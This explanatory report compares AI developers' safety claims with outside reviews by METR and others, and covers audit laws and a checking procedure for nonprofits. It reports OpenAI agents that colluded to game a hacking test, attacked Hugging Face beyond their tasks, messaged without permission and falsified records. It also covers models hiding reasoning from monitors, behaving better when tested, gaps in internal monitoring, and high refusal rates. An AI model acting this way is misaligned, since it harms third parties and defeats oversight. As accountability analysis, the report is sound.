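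Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Department of Commerce. At least every six months, the verifier would assess whether the company's precautions were adequate, including for models it used only internally. The verifier would send each report to the department and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't soften it before officials saw it. The company could redact the public version, but officials could read the full text and decide whether a redaction went too far. The verifier would also have to describe any important limits on its access. These rules would fix several weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's current arrangements with evaluators.

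The bill's ban on false statements is narrower than California's, because it covers only knowing falsehoods in the report a company publishes with a new model. (A separate penalty covers what the largest developers tell the government after an assessment.) But the bill would allow a fine of up to $1 million for each day a violation continued, so a company that left a required report unpublished for 90 days could owe up to $90 million.

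The EU's Code of Practice also commits companies that sign it to using outside evaluators for their most capable models, unless the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or they looked early and couldn't find anyone suitable.

| Scheme | Status in December 2026 | Who chooses the outside reviewer | Who pays | What happens to the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | Law; audits start in 2028 | Developer | Developer | The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied |
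| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law; no duty to have an audit | The company, if it wants an audit | The company may pay | The report goes to the company |
| FRONTIER Act annual audit | Proposed | Developer | Developer | The public gets a redacted copy |
| FRONTIER Act verifier | Proposed | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer, in practice | Officials get the report when the developer does; the public gets a redacted copy |
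| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary code under a binding law | Developer | Not specified | The developer gives available reports to the AI Office |
| White House accord | Voluntary promise | Developer | Not specified | A committee of the developer's board gets the report |

### The White House accord

The accord of September 29, 2026 is the weakest of these schemes. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed it with President Trump. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes much of the text. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls work, and an independent board committee to receive the reports.

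The accord has no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Its four promises don't include publishing the auditor's findings. Anthropic could keep its promise with METR's 11 weeks of investigation, while another company could do so with a much shallower review. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

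The White House has a separate voluntary scheme for vetting models before release, but the public knows even less about it. In August, Forlini (2026) reported that officials had no plans to publish the framework and that only a select group of companies would know the details. If a developer says its model passed this process, readers cannot tell how hard it was to pass.

### Enforcement and the Federal Trade Commission

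Most of these laws are too new to have much of an enforcement record. New York's isn't in force yet, the Illinois audits are more than a year away, and the Commission has been able to fine AI developers only since August. Only California's Attorney General could take the Midas Project's complaint about Grok 4.5's missing reports to court.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, may act sooner because it can use laws that have existed for decades. On September 30 it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* cites an anonymous source who said the agency would examine whether the companies had broken laws against unfair and deceptive practices. The FTC planned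 to send formal demands for information and seek testimony from top executives.

These powers matter because a company can refuse a request from METR but not a lawful demand from the FTC. The FTC has treated broken privacy promises as deception, so it might be able to punish a company that publicly promised an outside audit and never had one. But an investigation isn't evidence of guilt. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that, as of October 1, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violations.

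### Objections to mandatory audits

One objection is that audits will become box-ticking. The Illinois audit and the FRONTIER Act's annual audit mainly check whether a company followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. Legal penalties might make this worse, because under SB 53 a large developer can be liable for breaking its own rules and can most easily reduce that risk by promising less. Several developers have weakened their pledges, though nobody has shown that SB 53 was the reason.

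The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would partly solve this problem, because they would judge whether the precautions were good enough. But the bill defines protection as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier could therefore approve a fairly dangerous model if it expected very large benefits.

There is also little agreement on how to do these audits. Citizen Portal reports that a California Chamber of Commerce witness told lawmakers AB 1405 was premature because AI auditing lacks objective standards. She warned that a registry without clear standards would lead to audits of uneven quality and "breed distrust". This criticism of a registry alone is fair, since people may mistake registration for proof of competence. SB 813 should help by setting criteria for expertise and independence, if the state writes good criteria.

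Cost is a weaker objection for the biggest companies. A developer that barely met the FRONTIER Act's higher threshold would spend about $3.3 billion a year on AI. Continuous auditing at $5 million a year, in line with AVERI's rough estimates for its higher AI Assurance Levels, would add only about 0.15% to that. Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, argues in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that the bill spares start-ups by covering only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models.

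The shortage of auditors is harder to fix, because only a few dozen organizations in the world do this work. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would not need a verifier until a year after the government had licensed one with room for new clients, so a shortage could delay the whole scheme. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a different proposal, under which CAISI would have to test every frontier model before release. Developers could release a model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline, so the rule's effectiveness would depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish the tests on time.

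The most serious objection is that auditors may end up serving the companies that hire them. Every scheme in the table lets the developer choose its reviewer, just as the factories in Gujarat chose the auditors who reported so few violations. In California, an early version of AB 1405 would have stopped auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final version only stops them from seeking a job while the audit is under way.

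If the law required audits, a developer couldn't respond to a harsh report by giving them up, but it could still hire a more lenient auditor next time. The FRONTIER Act would make that riskier by letting the Department of Commerce order a new assessment to check a verifier's findings, much like the back-checks in Gujarat.

The bill would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except in cases of willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. This might encourage more organizations to become verifiers, but it would remove one penalty for careless work. The main penalty left would be losing the licence. A verifier could lose it if a model it had approved turned out to lack acceptable protection, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate solution that the developer failed to carry out. That would give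 verifiers a good reason to put their doubts in writing, but it may also tempt them to warn about everything, making their warnings less informative.

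## Comparing the two when both judged the same thing

The laws that would make outside audits routine are not yet in force, so readers have to compare developers and watchdogs using a few voluntary cases. In most of them, METR checked a claim by Anthropic or an event at OpenAI, using evidence the company supplied.

An outside reviewer can agree with a developer's conclusion about a danger but find the evidence for it inadequate. A weak method can give the right answer while models are fairly harmless, then fail when they become more dangerous. The table therefore shows separately whether reviewers agreed with the conclusion and whether they found the evidence adequate.

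| Case | Agreement on the conclusion | Agreement on the evidence | Direction of any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (October 2025) | Yes | Mostly | Anthropic overconfident in places |
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | Yes | Partly; METR found several supporting claims weak | Anthropic's tests may have missed bad behaviour |
| Automated research with Opus 4.6 (May 2026) | Yes | No | Anthropic too reassuring |
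| Automated research in Anthropic's August report (November 2026) | Yes on the risk, but not on the early warning threshold | No | Anthropic too reassuring |
| Anthropic's pace of progress (November 2026) | Roughly | Largely the same data, plus newer models | Anthropic's published figures slightly low; METR staff had expected less |
| Attack on Hugging Face (August 2026) | The investigators didn't check OpenAI's report | OpenAI supplied nearly all of it | Investigators' AI tools may have been too kind to the agents |
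| Anthropic and OpenAI testing each other (2025) | Mixed | Each used its own tests | No clear error |

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In October 2025, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe, such as secretly weakening safety research. Anthropic's general reasons were that the models were unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, couldn't reliably hide their reasoning during such tasks, and probably had no stable dangerous goals.

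For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the unredacted report and an internal critique by another Anthropic team, looked at samples of test data, and interviewed key employees. It agreed with 14 of the 16 claims it assessed and mostly agreed with the other two, which were about hidden reasoning and dangerous goals. METR thought Opus 4 could act on a simple bad motive without writing it down in its reasoning, so Anthropic might be too confident that monitors would notice it.

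METR also rejected some evidence for claims it believed. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 was easy to trick with malicious prompts, and that this suggested a limit on how complex a plan it could carry out. METR thought this was barely evidence, since a model can be both capable and easy to trick.

METR and Anthropic disagreed more before publication than readers can see in the final documents. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic changed its report and answered more questions, the final review listed three significant issues and nine minor ones. Close agreement between a developer and a reviewer can therefore mean that the reviewer found problems and the developer fixed them.

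In its review, METR called the risk "low" in the summary and "very low" later. Anthropic now uses those words for two different ratings, but METR used both for the same risk, so it would be a mistake to read much into a reviewer's choice between them.

In March 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe caused by Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It objected mainly to Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour. Opus 4.6 might have behaved better because it recognised the tests, and METR knew of some mildly bad behaviour that the tests had missed and suspected there was more.

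METR also said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence against frequent or obvious trouble, but weak evidence about rare catastrophes. A model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in those weeks would get through them without one 99% of the time, and a model with a 10% chance would do so 90% of the time, so weeks without a catastrophe barely help distinguish the two. METR's agreement also came too late to affect the decision to release the model.

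METR was much more critical in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field.

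One of its objections was to how Anthropic counted the answers to a staff survey. Someone had left a question blank, and Anthropic's summary counted the blank as a "no", which made the result look slightly more reassuring than it was.

The small number of people surveyed was probably a bigger problem than the blank. Suppose ten employees are asked whether a model can do their job, and all ten say no. Statistically, up to 26% of similar employees could still think it can. If one of the ten "no" answers was really a blank, that figure rises to 28%. The miscount matters mainly because it suggests carelessness, since anyone who checked the raw answers should have caught it.

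Anthropic revised its report in response. METR reviewed the revised version in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and again concluded that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

Anthropic's next risk report, published in mid-August, rated the risk from automated research as "low", though rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found noticeably less conviction behind that rating than before. METR published its reviews of the misalignment and automated research sections on October 20 and November 5, about ten and twelve weeks after the report. Anthropic finished training two more models in that time. An outside review this slow can show whether a company reasons well, but readers may still have to rely on the company's own statements about its newest model.

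In the November review, METR questioned Anthropic's claim about the early warning threshold. According to KSL, METR also thought the public risk report understated the acceleration. Anthropic may therefore have known more than it published.

The errors METR found in these reviews mostly made Anthropic's models look safer than the evidence showed. This may be partly because METR was looking for overconfidence and would have had less reason to mention an argument that was too pessimistic. Anthropic sometimes chooses the more cautious option, as when it raised its misalignment rating even though it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower one. Still, these reviews give readers a reason to trust Anthropic's conclusions a little more than the confidence it expresses in them.

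### How fast Anthropic is speeding up

METR's other November report was about how quickly Anthropic was making progress and how much of the speedup was due to AI. People often merge these two questions. A faster pace doesn't show that AI caused it, because a company can also speed up by hiring more researchers, buying more computers or having a good idea.

METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's own index of test scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

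METR was confident that the acceleration was not simply the result of the company increasing its training computing power more quickly. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that about 80% of it came from using AI, though METR considered that number very uncertain.

The two estimates together imply that the pace has doubled and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. If the old pace was 1, the new pace is 2, and without AI it would be 1.2. AI is therefore multiplying the pace by roughly 1.7 (2 divided by 1.2). That figure would be 1.2 if the overall pace has risen only 1.3 times, and 2.1 if it has tripled. AI's full effect could be somewhat larger, because Anthropic's researchers were already getting some help from AI before October 2025.

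This helps explain how METR and Anthropic could disagree about the threshold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. A doubling of the overall pace, 80% of it due to AI, doesn't clearly contradict that, but does make it plausible that Anthropic had reached the threshold, especially by October. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than her colleagues' review, writing in a comment Zvi quotes that it looked as if Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

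Anthropic had been publishing its own estimates before METR finished. Zvi reports that Anthropic estimated the speedup at 1.5 times or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier, and at about 1.7 times in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate of 1.9 was higher because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models. Both of Anthropic's figures fall within METR's confidence interval, so there is little evidence that the company hid a large difference in these cards.

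The figures are similar, but METR's does not independently confirm Anthropic's, because METR used Anthropic's index and data. It also worked most closely with the two Anthropic employees it thought knew the most about measuring the acceleration. These employees helped collect data, did some of the analysis and gave METR feedback. If the index exaggerates progress, both estimates are probably too high. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow. It also gave reasons why it might have underestimated the acceleration, such as AI taking over more research tasks.

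According to Rodriguez, Anthropic's redactions to METR's roughly 100-page report removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate. Readers can judge the figure for the overall pace a little better than the one for AI's contribution, because METR could publish the test-score trend. McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, wrote in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He also said Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

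Estimates of how much AI helps individual employees are much higher, and readers can easily confuse them with the overall pace.

| Figure | Whose estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 12 times | Anthropic staff, in informal polls | How productive they felt with the newest internal model, compared with no AI |
| 8 times | Anthropic | Code added per engineer per day in spring 2026, compared with 2021 to 2024 |
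| 4 times | Anthropic | Staff productivity with Claude Mythos |
| More than 2 times | Thomas Kwa of METR | A researcher's total output, inferred from the amount of code |
| 1.9 times | METR | Growth in Anthropic's test scores, compared with before October 2025 |

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Staff had answered with little thought, and a company doesn't move 12 times faster just because each person works 12 times faster. They may all be waiting for the same computers to finish an experiment. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the company's own figure of eight times "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity, because more code isn't necessarily better. That admission makes the rest of the company's account more believable.

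The claim that AI made Anthropic employees four times as productive was harder to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests asking whether Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood's author thought it very unlikely that AI was that useful to the company. METR's later finding doesn't settle whether the claim was right, because people working four times as fast could still only double the pace of progress if computing power was limiting them.

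Watchdogs could learn some things about the pace of AI progress from outside the companies. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capabilities. It attributed the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. But test scores alone couldn't show how much AI was contributing to research at Anthropic.

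### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. They were meant to work separately but worked together, mainly to learn how a hacking test would score them. OpenAI published its own report on the attack, and two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research conducted an outside investigation over three visits totaling six days. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave the investigators free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

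OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. These covered which models were involved, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the bad behaviour.

The answer to that question was partly yes. The test's creators estimate that agents can't break into 30% to 40% of the target programs in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. This explanation is fairly favourable to OpenAI, since it means the test is partly to blame. But Wijk and colleagues also found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks, which a badly designed test doesn't excuse.

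The agreement excluded some of the most important questions for anyone deciding whether to trust OpenAI's models. The investigators could not assess whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned remedies.

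OpenAI also limited the dates the outside report covered, to June 26 through July 13. In a presentation at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI disclosed that agents had been communicating without permission since May and had kept compromising its own systems after July 13. The developer's account therefore covered a longer period than the outside report. Someone who read only the outside findings and ignored their limits could have thought the problem was smaller than OpenAI had already admitted.

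The investigators' evidence improved between visits. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of a break-in. They could use that sample to study the attackers, but not to estimate what share of the agents took part. On the last visit they received 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had. These covered nearly all of the agents that had used the main message board, so the investigators could estimate that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents, or 58%, had joined the attack.

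They also checked whether the larger set was complete, without relying on OpenAI's assurance that it was. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that had written them, and estimated that the agents in their data had written well over 95% of the relevant messages, although parts of many transcripts were missing. They had also made a small error because of the early data, mistaking one agent's name for a phase of a project.

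The investigators had to take some things on trust. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign that it had. They couldn't run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had shut it down. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. Some agents had also falsified parts of their records. The investigators found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all small and obvious, but couldn't rule out better-hidden ones.

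Another weakness was that the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the agents. It produced more than a thousand pages. It overlooked a large amount of data for one draft chart, invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and described an agent's deceptive act without making clear that the act was malicious. The investigators missed some of its errors for a while and expected that others remained. They had no specific evidence that Sol had lied, but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

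The investigators thought Sol's summaries might make the agents seem less deceptive than they were, or more impressive and better coordinated. They also wrote that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their decisions about the text, though they stood by their findings. The summaries could make the report gentler on the agents, and the concern about future invitations could make it gentler on OpenAI.

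The outside investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's report before the company published it, and checking its claims wasn't part of their job. OpenAI also drew partly on their work when it wrote its report. If the two accounts match, this is partly because they share evidence and OpenAI borrowed from the investigators. The outside report is good evidence of what the agents did between July 7 and July 13, because the investigators could trace messages and read the agents' raw reasoning. Readers still need another source on why OpenAI took so long to notice and whether its remedies will work.

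### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models and published the results in August. Both companies loosened some of their safeguards for the tests, so the models may have behaved worse than they would for ordinary customers.

As an outside evaluator, a competitor has skills and computing power that many nonprofits lack, but it also benefits if its rival looks bad. In this exercise, both companies knew they were about to publish verdicts on each other's models, which may have discouraged unfair criticism and perhaps some fair criticism as well.

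Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own Claude models to help with simulated misuse, such as planning attacks or making drugs. This was useful because OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Anthropic also reported that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well as or better than its own models overall. Praising a competitor went against Anthropic's interest, so this finding is stronger evidence than the criticism.

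OpenAI found that Claude models were good at following the right instructions when a user's request conflicted with the developer's, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In a test of factual questions, Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused much less often but made more false statements. Each company could present this result as a success, since Anthropic prefers a cautious model and OpenAI prefers a more useful one.

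Neither company was checking a conclusion the other had published, and each had designed most of its tests with its own models in mind, so the results don't establish which company's self-reports are more accurate. However, they show that a rival can find problems within weeks using little more than the public product, and can sometimes admit that its competitor did better.

### When the watchdog was wrong

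METR's researchers underestimated how much Anthropic was speeding up. Zvi reports that before their investigation they hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If Greenblatt meant AI's contribution and not the overall pace, his forecast should be compared with a speedup of about 1.7 times. It still looks low, and would be right only if the true acceleration was near the bottom of METR's range.

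In September, Anthropic's system cards were closer to METR's eventual answer on this question than METR's own expectations were. METR's staff changed their minds once they saw the company's data, which suggests that their earlier mistake came from lack of access rather than reluctance to believe bad news.

At least one METR staff member had expected more. In July, Kwa (2026) used the growth in Anthropic's code to argue that AI coding tools had more than doubled its researchers' output. He noted that others at METR disagreed, and that Claude had checked his mathematics but no other person had. A watchdog's staff can hold a wide range of opinions that its official view doesn't reflect, and so can a developer's.

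An earlier METR experiment may have encouraged doubts about AI's usefulness. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the summary of the July 2025 study. METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The programmers thought AI had cut the time they needed by 20%, but it had increased that time by 19%.

This doesn't mean METR made a mistake, but its experiment tested tools from early 2025, and the result soon went out of date. METR still had good reason to conclude that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them, which is why it later distrusted Anthropic's staff surveys. In August 2025 it began a second experiment with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The new programmers were about 4% faster with AI, though the true effect could have been anywhere from 15% faster to 9% slower.

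METR (2026) thought even this estimate was probably too low, because the programmers and tasks that benefited most from AI were more likely to be missing from the experiment. It started redesigning the study and said that AI had probably begun to speed up such work by late 2025. The 19% slowdown was a sound result, but anyone still citing it in 2026 would have been using it to support a claim METR no longer believed.

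METR also became less comfortable with OpenAI's ability to catch misbehaviour after looking more closely. Its mild reassurance in June 2026 looks too generous, because in October a METR employee and a Redwood employee published several new vulnerabilities they had found during three weeks of attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring.

In these cases METR underestimated either what AI could do or how easily a company could lose track of it. This is some evidence against the idea that METR reaches alarming conclusions to please its donors. But METR is only one watchdog, and an unusually careful one. Campaign groups that rarely have inside access may make different mistakes.

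Watchdogs' errors are also harder to find than developers'. METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports in detail, but nobody regularly reviews METR's work as closely. Outsiders can't check most of METR's November reasoning because Anthropic removed the evidence. Most of the mistakes described here are public because METR or its staff reported them, which is to their credit, but others may have gone unnoticed.

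### The companies that never appear

All of these cases involve Anthropic or OpenAI, and all but one involve METR. METR's pilot study of companies' internal AI agents also covered Google and Meta. xAI and DeepSeek have had no comparable inside review, so these cases can't show how far to trust a developer that keeps outsiders out.

Companies that allow outside reviews are probably more careful than average, so the reviews make developers as a group look more reliable than they are. Suppose half of all developers are careful and half are careless. An outside reviewer would agree with 90% of the careful companies' safety conclusions and 30% of the careless ones', or 60% overall. If 80% of the careful companies allow a review but only 10% of the careless ones do, the reviewer will agree with 83% of the conclusions it sees. That figure is far too high for the companies that refuse a review. The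 reviewer would agree with only about 41% of their conclusions, because most of them are careless.

A cooperating company also chooses when to cooperate and on what. Anthropic asked METR to review particular sections of its reports, and OpenAI agreed to questions about one incident. A developer can invite outsiders to examine only its strongest arguments. It can also ask for comments on a draft and fix the problems before anyone else sees them, as Anthropic did in 2025. The final report is better as a result, which makes it a poor guide to the quality of reports that no outsider has reviewed.

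Companies sometimes make choices that expose them to criticism. OpenAI let investigators in after a serious failure, when it must have expected embarrassing findings, and Anthropic gave METR the data that led it to question one of Anthropic's claims. Neither choice would have made sense for a company that wanted only praise. But Hugging Face had already detected the attack, so OpenAI was going to face questions anyway. If a similar incident stayed inside a less open company, there might never be a report from either the developer or a watchdog.

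## A procedure for a nonprofit without technical staff

Few nonprofits have anyone whose job includes checking claims about AI. In a survey that Bridgespan (2026) ran with NTEN, a network for nonprofit technology staff, only 8% of respondents reported having a formal plan for using AI. Even so, one or two people can usually learn enough in an afternoon to make a sensible decision, as long as they check only the developer and watchdog claims that matter to it.

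### Begin with the decision

A charity choosing a chatbot for its helpline needs to know whether the product answers clients correctly and how it responds to people in distress. METR's reports won't help much, because METR studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. Much of OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra likewise covers misaligned behaviour and how OpenAI monitors for it. A model that poses almost no risk of a catastrophe could still give a tenant the wrong deadline for challenging an eviction.

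| Who is deciding | Claim to check | Useful evidence | Evidence of little use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A charity choosing a tool | The product answers our clients correctly | A test on the charity's own questions | Reviews of catastrophic risk |
| A funder asked to pay for a grantee's AI tool | The grantee would notice and correct the tool's mistakes | The grantee's test results and record of errors | The developer's launch post |
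| A campaign group accusing a developer | The company broke a particular promise | Old and new versions of the company's framework | Scores on capability tests |

The funder in the table is mainly judging the grantee, so a good model isn't enough. The Center for Effective Philanthropy has published a checklist grantmakers can use to find out whether a nonprofit is thinking critically about the AI it wants to use.

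### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, listed five kinds of evidence that someone without expertise can use to choose between experts who disagree: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Only an expert can judge the prediction today, but anyone in Santa Fe on that date can see whether it was right. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right probably knows something that other people don't.

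Claims about a helpline tool are much easier to check this way than claims about catastrophic risk, which would mean waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens. A charity's advisers have more expertise than the AI developer in judging the tool's answers, and they already know the correct answers to last year's enquiries, so they can soon find out whether the tool gets them right.

Evidence about interests is often the easiest to find. But Goldman warns that a whole field can share a bias, for example if its researchers habitually exaggerate their evidence to attract funding. Evaluators compete for donations too, so a nonprofit should ask what both evaluators and developers gain.

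Arguments are less useful to a novice, who usually can't tell whether the technical premises are true. Goldman suggests watching whether each side can answer the other's objections. If METR finds a gap in a risk report and Anthropic fills it or explains why it doesn't matter, that is a good sign even for a reader who can't follow the details. Quick and polished replies are weak evidence of expertise, since a company with a large press office can produce them whether or not it is right.

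Credentials don't help much yet, because AI auditing has few established ones and California's register of auditors won't open until 2029. Goldman treats a credential as a form of agreement, in which the certifying body vouches that the holder shares its methods and basic beliefs. If a vendor displays a badge for "responsible AI", it helps to ask who awarded it and what the vendor had to do to get it.

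The easiest mistake to make is counting how many experts agree. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, however many followers there are.

Chatbots can have the same problem. McGill University researchers studied the 2026 election in Quebec, where most newsrooms had blocked chatbots from collecting their content. Global News' *Many Quebec voters got false election information from chatbot, MPs hear* reports that in the last three weeks of the campaign, 39% of ChatGPT's voting advice came from one error-filled hobby website. Several voters could have compared answers, found that they matched, and all been wrong. Ten news stories saying that outsiders approved a model may likewise all rely on one paragraph in its system card, so it is better to count the original sources than the stories repeating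 them.

Applying these criteria also takes some expertise, because a novice may not notice that two tests share a flaw. The procedure below therefore relies mostly on factual questions, such as who paid for a report, and on claims that a nonprofit can test for itself.

### Seven steps in about two hours

| Step | Minutes | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the claim in one sentence | 10 | It contains the word "safe" without naming a danger, or no finding would change your decision |
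| 2. Find the developer's document and an outside one | 20 | They cover a different model, or all the outside document's facts come from the developer |
| 3. Read the pages on limits, funding and redactions first | 35 | You can't name anything that the testers failed to check |
| 4. Answer the four questions below about each source | 25 | Your answers are adjectives, such as "independent" |
| 5. Look for a disagreement | 15 | You have read only one side of a dispute |
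| 6. Decide | 10 | You can't say what evidence would have led to a different decision |
| 7. Set a date to look again | 5 | Nobody is responsible for it, or the vendor can change the model before then without telling you |

If the sentence in step 1 contains "and", it probably makes two claims that need different evidence. If step 2 turns up nothing about the claim, it makes sense to skip the reading and test the product.

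Nobody can read a whole system card in 35 minutes, but searching for words such as "limitation", "regression", "uncertain" and "system prompt" will find many of the most useful pages. (A system prompt is the standing instructions a company gives a model before the user types anything.) In an outside report, "funding", "conflict", "access" and "redacted" are better search terms. If there is a redaction statement, it helps to check whether it covers everything the developer removed or only what affected the conclusions. Some evaluators post their full reports on their own websites, according to NPR, while the system cards that mention their results can give few details.

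For step 4, the same four questions apply to every source:

- **Access:** What could the source see, and for how long?
- **Gain:** What would it gain or lose by reaching a different conclusion?
- **Payment:** Who paid for the work, including with free products or staff?
- **Control:** Who chose the questions, and who could change or block the text?

"Unknown" is an acceptable answer, but it should count against the source. A developer writing about its own model always does badly on gain, payment and control. Its document can still be very useful if the developer admits a problem in it.

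Step 5 is to search for the document's title with "review" or "criticism", then look for the other side's reply. It helps to note whether they disagree about the conclusions or the evidence. METR, for example, has usually accepted Anthropic's conclusions about risk but found some of the evidence for them weak. If 15 minutes of searching turns up no disagreement, "none found" is the accurate entry, since there may still be one.

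The date in step 7 matters because AI products change quickly. During the Quebec campaign, ChatGPT recommended a political party one day and declined to do so the next. For a tool that clients use, it is reasonable to repeat the check every three months, and sooner if the vendor changes the model.

Two hours is enough when staff can catch the tool's mistakes before anyone is harmed, but a product that gives medical advice or decides who receives help needs more time.

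### A nonprofit's test of seven chatbots

In autumn 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) tested whether AI chatbots give voters correct information, a claim that mattered to its work on democracy. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that the Dewey Square Group put real voters' questions to seven services for IFPG. In October, 13.9% of the answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or outdated. Errors in 5.9% of answers could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

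Error rates varied widely between products. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to about a third of the voting questions, Copilot to a quarter and ChatGPT to a tenth. If IFPG asked all seven services equally often, the other four averaged only about 7%. A buyer therefore needs the figure for the particular product, since the average for "AI chatbots" could be far too high or too low.

Anthropic objected that IFPG had run part of the test through Claude's API, the interface developers use to build their own products on Claude. The company said some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active there. IFPG replied that, in a separate internal study, Claude's answers through the API were comparable to those on the website. In its statement to NPR, Microsoft didn't dispute the findings and said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

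Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle. *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) lists a banner that sends Claude's users to TurboVote, a voting information service, when they ask how to vote, but it doesn't test how well the banner works. Someone using Claude through another company's product might never see it. The banner also wouldn't correct a wrong date in Claude's answer. When asked about voting in a Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones, and a voter who trusted the answer could have ignored the banner.

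Neither side's statement settles the dispute, because Anthropic said only that safeguards "may" have been inactive, and IFPG's comparison was internal. A sceptical reader could learn a good deal in an afternoon by asking the same 30 questions on Claude's website and checking the answers against official election sites.

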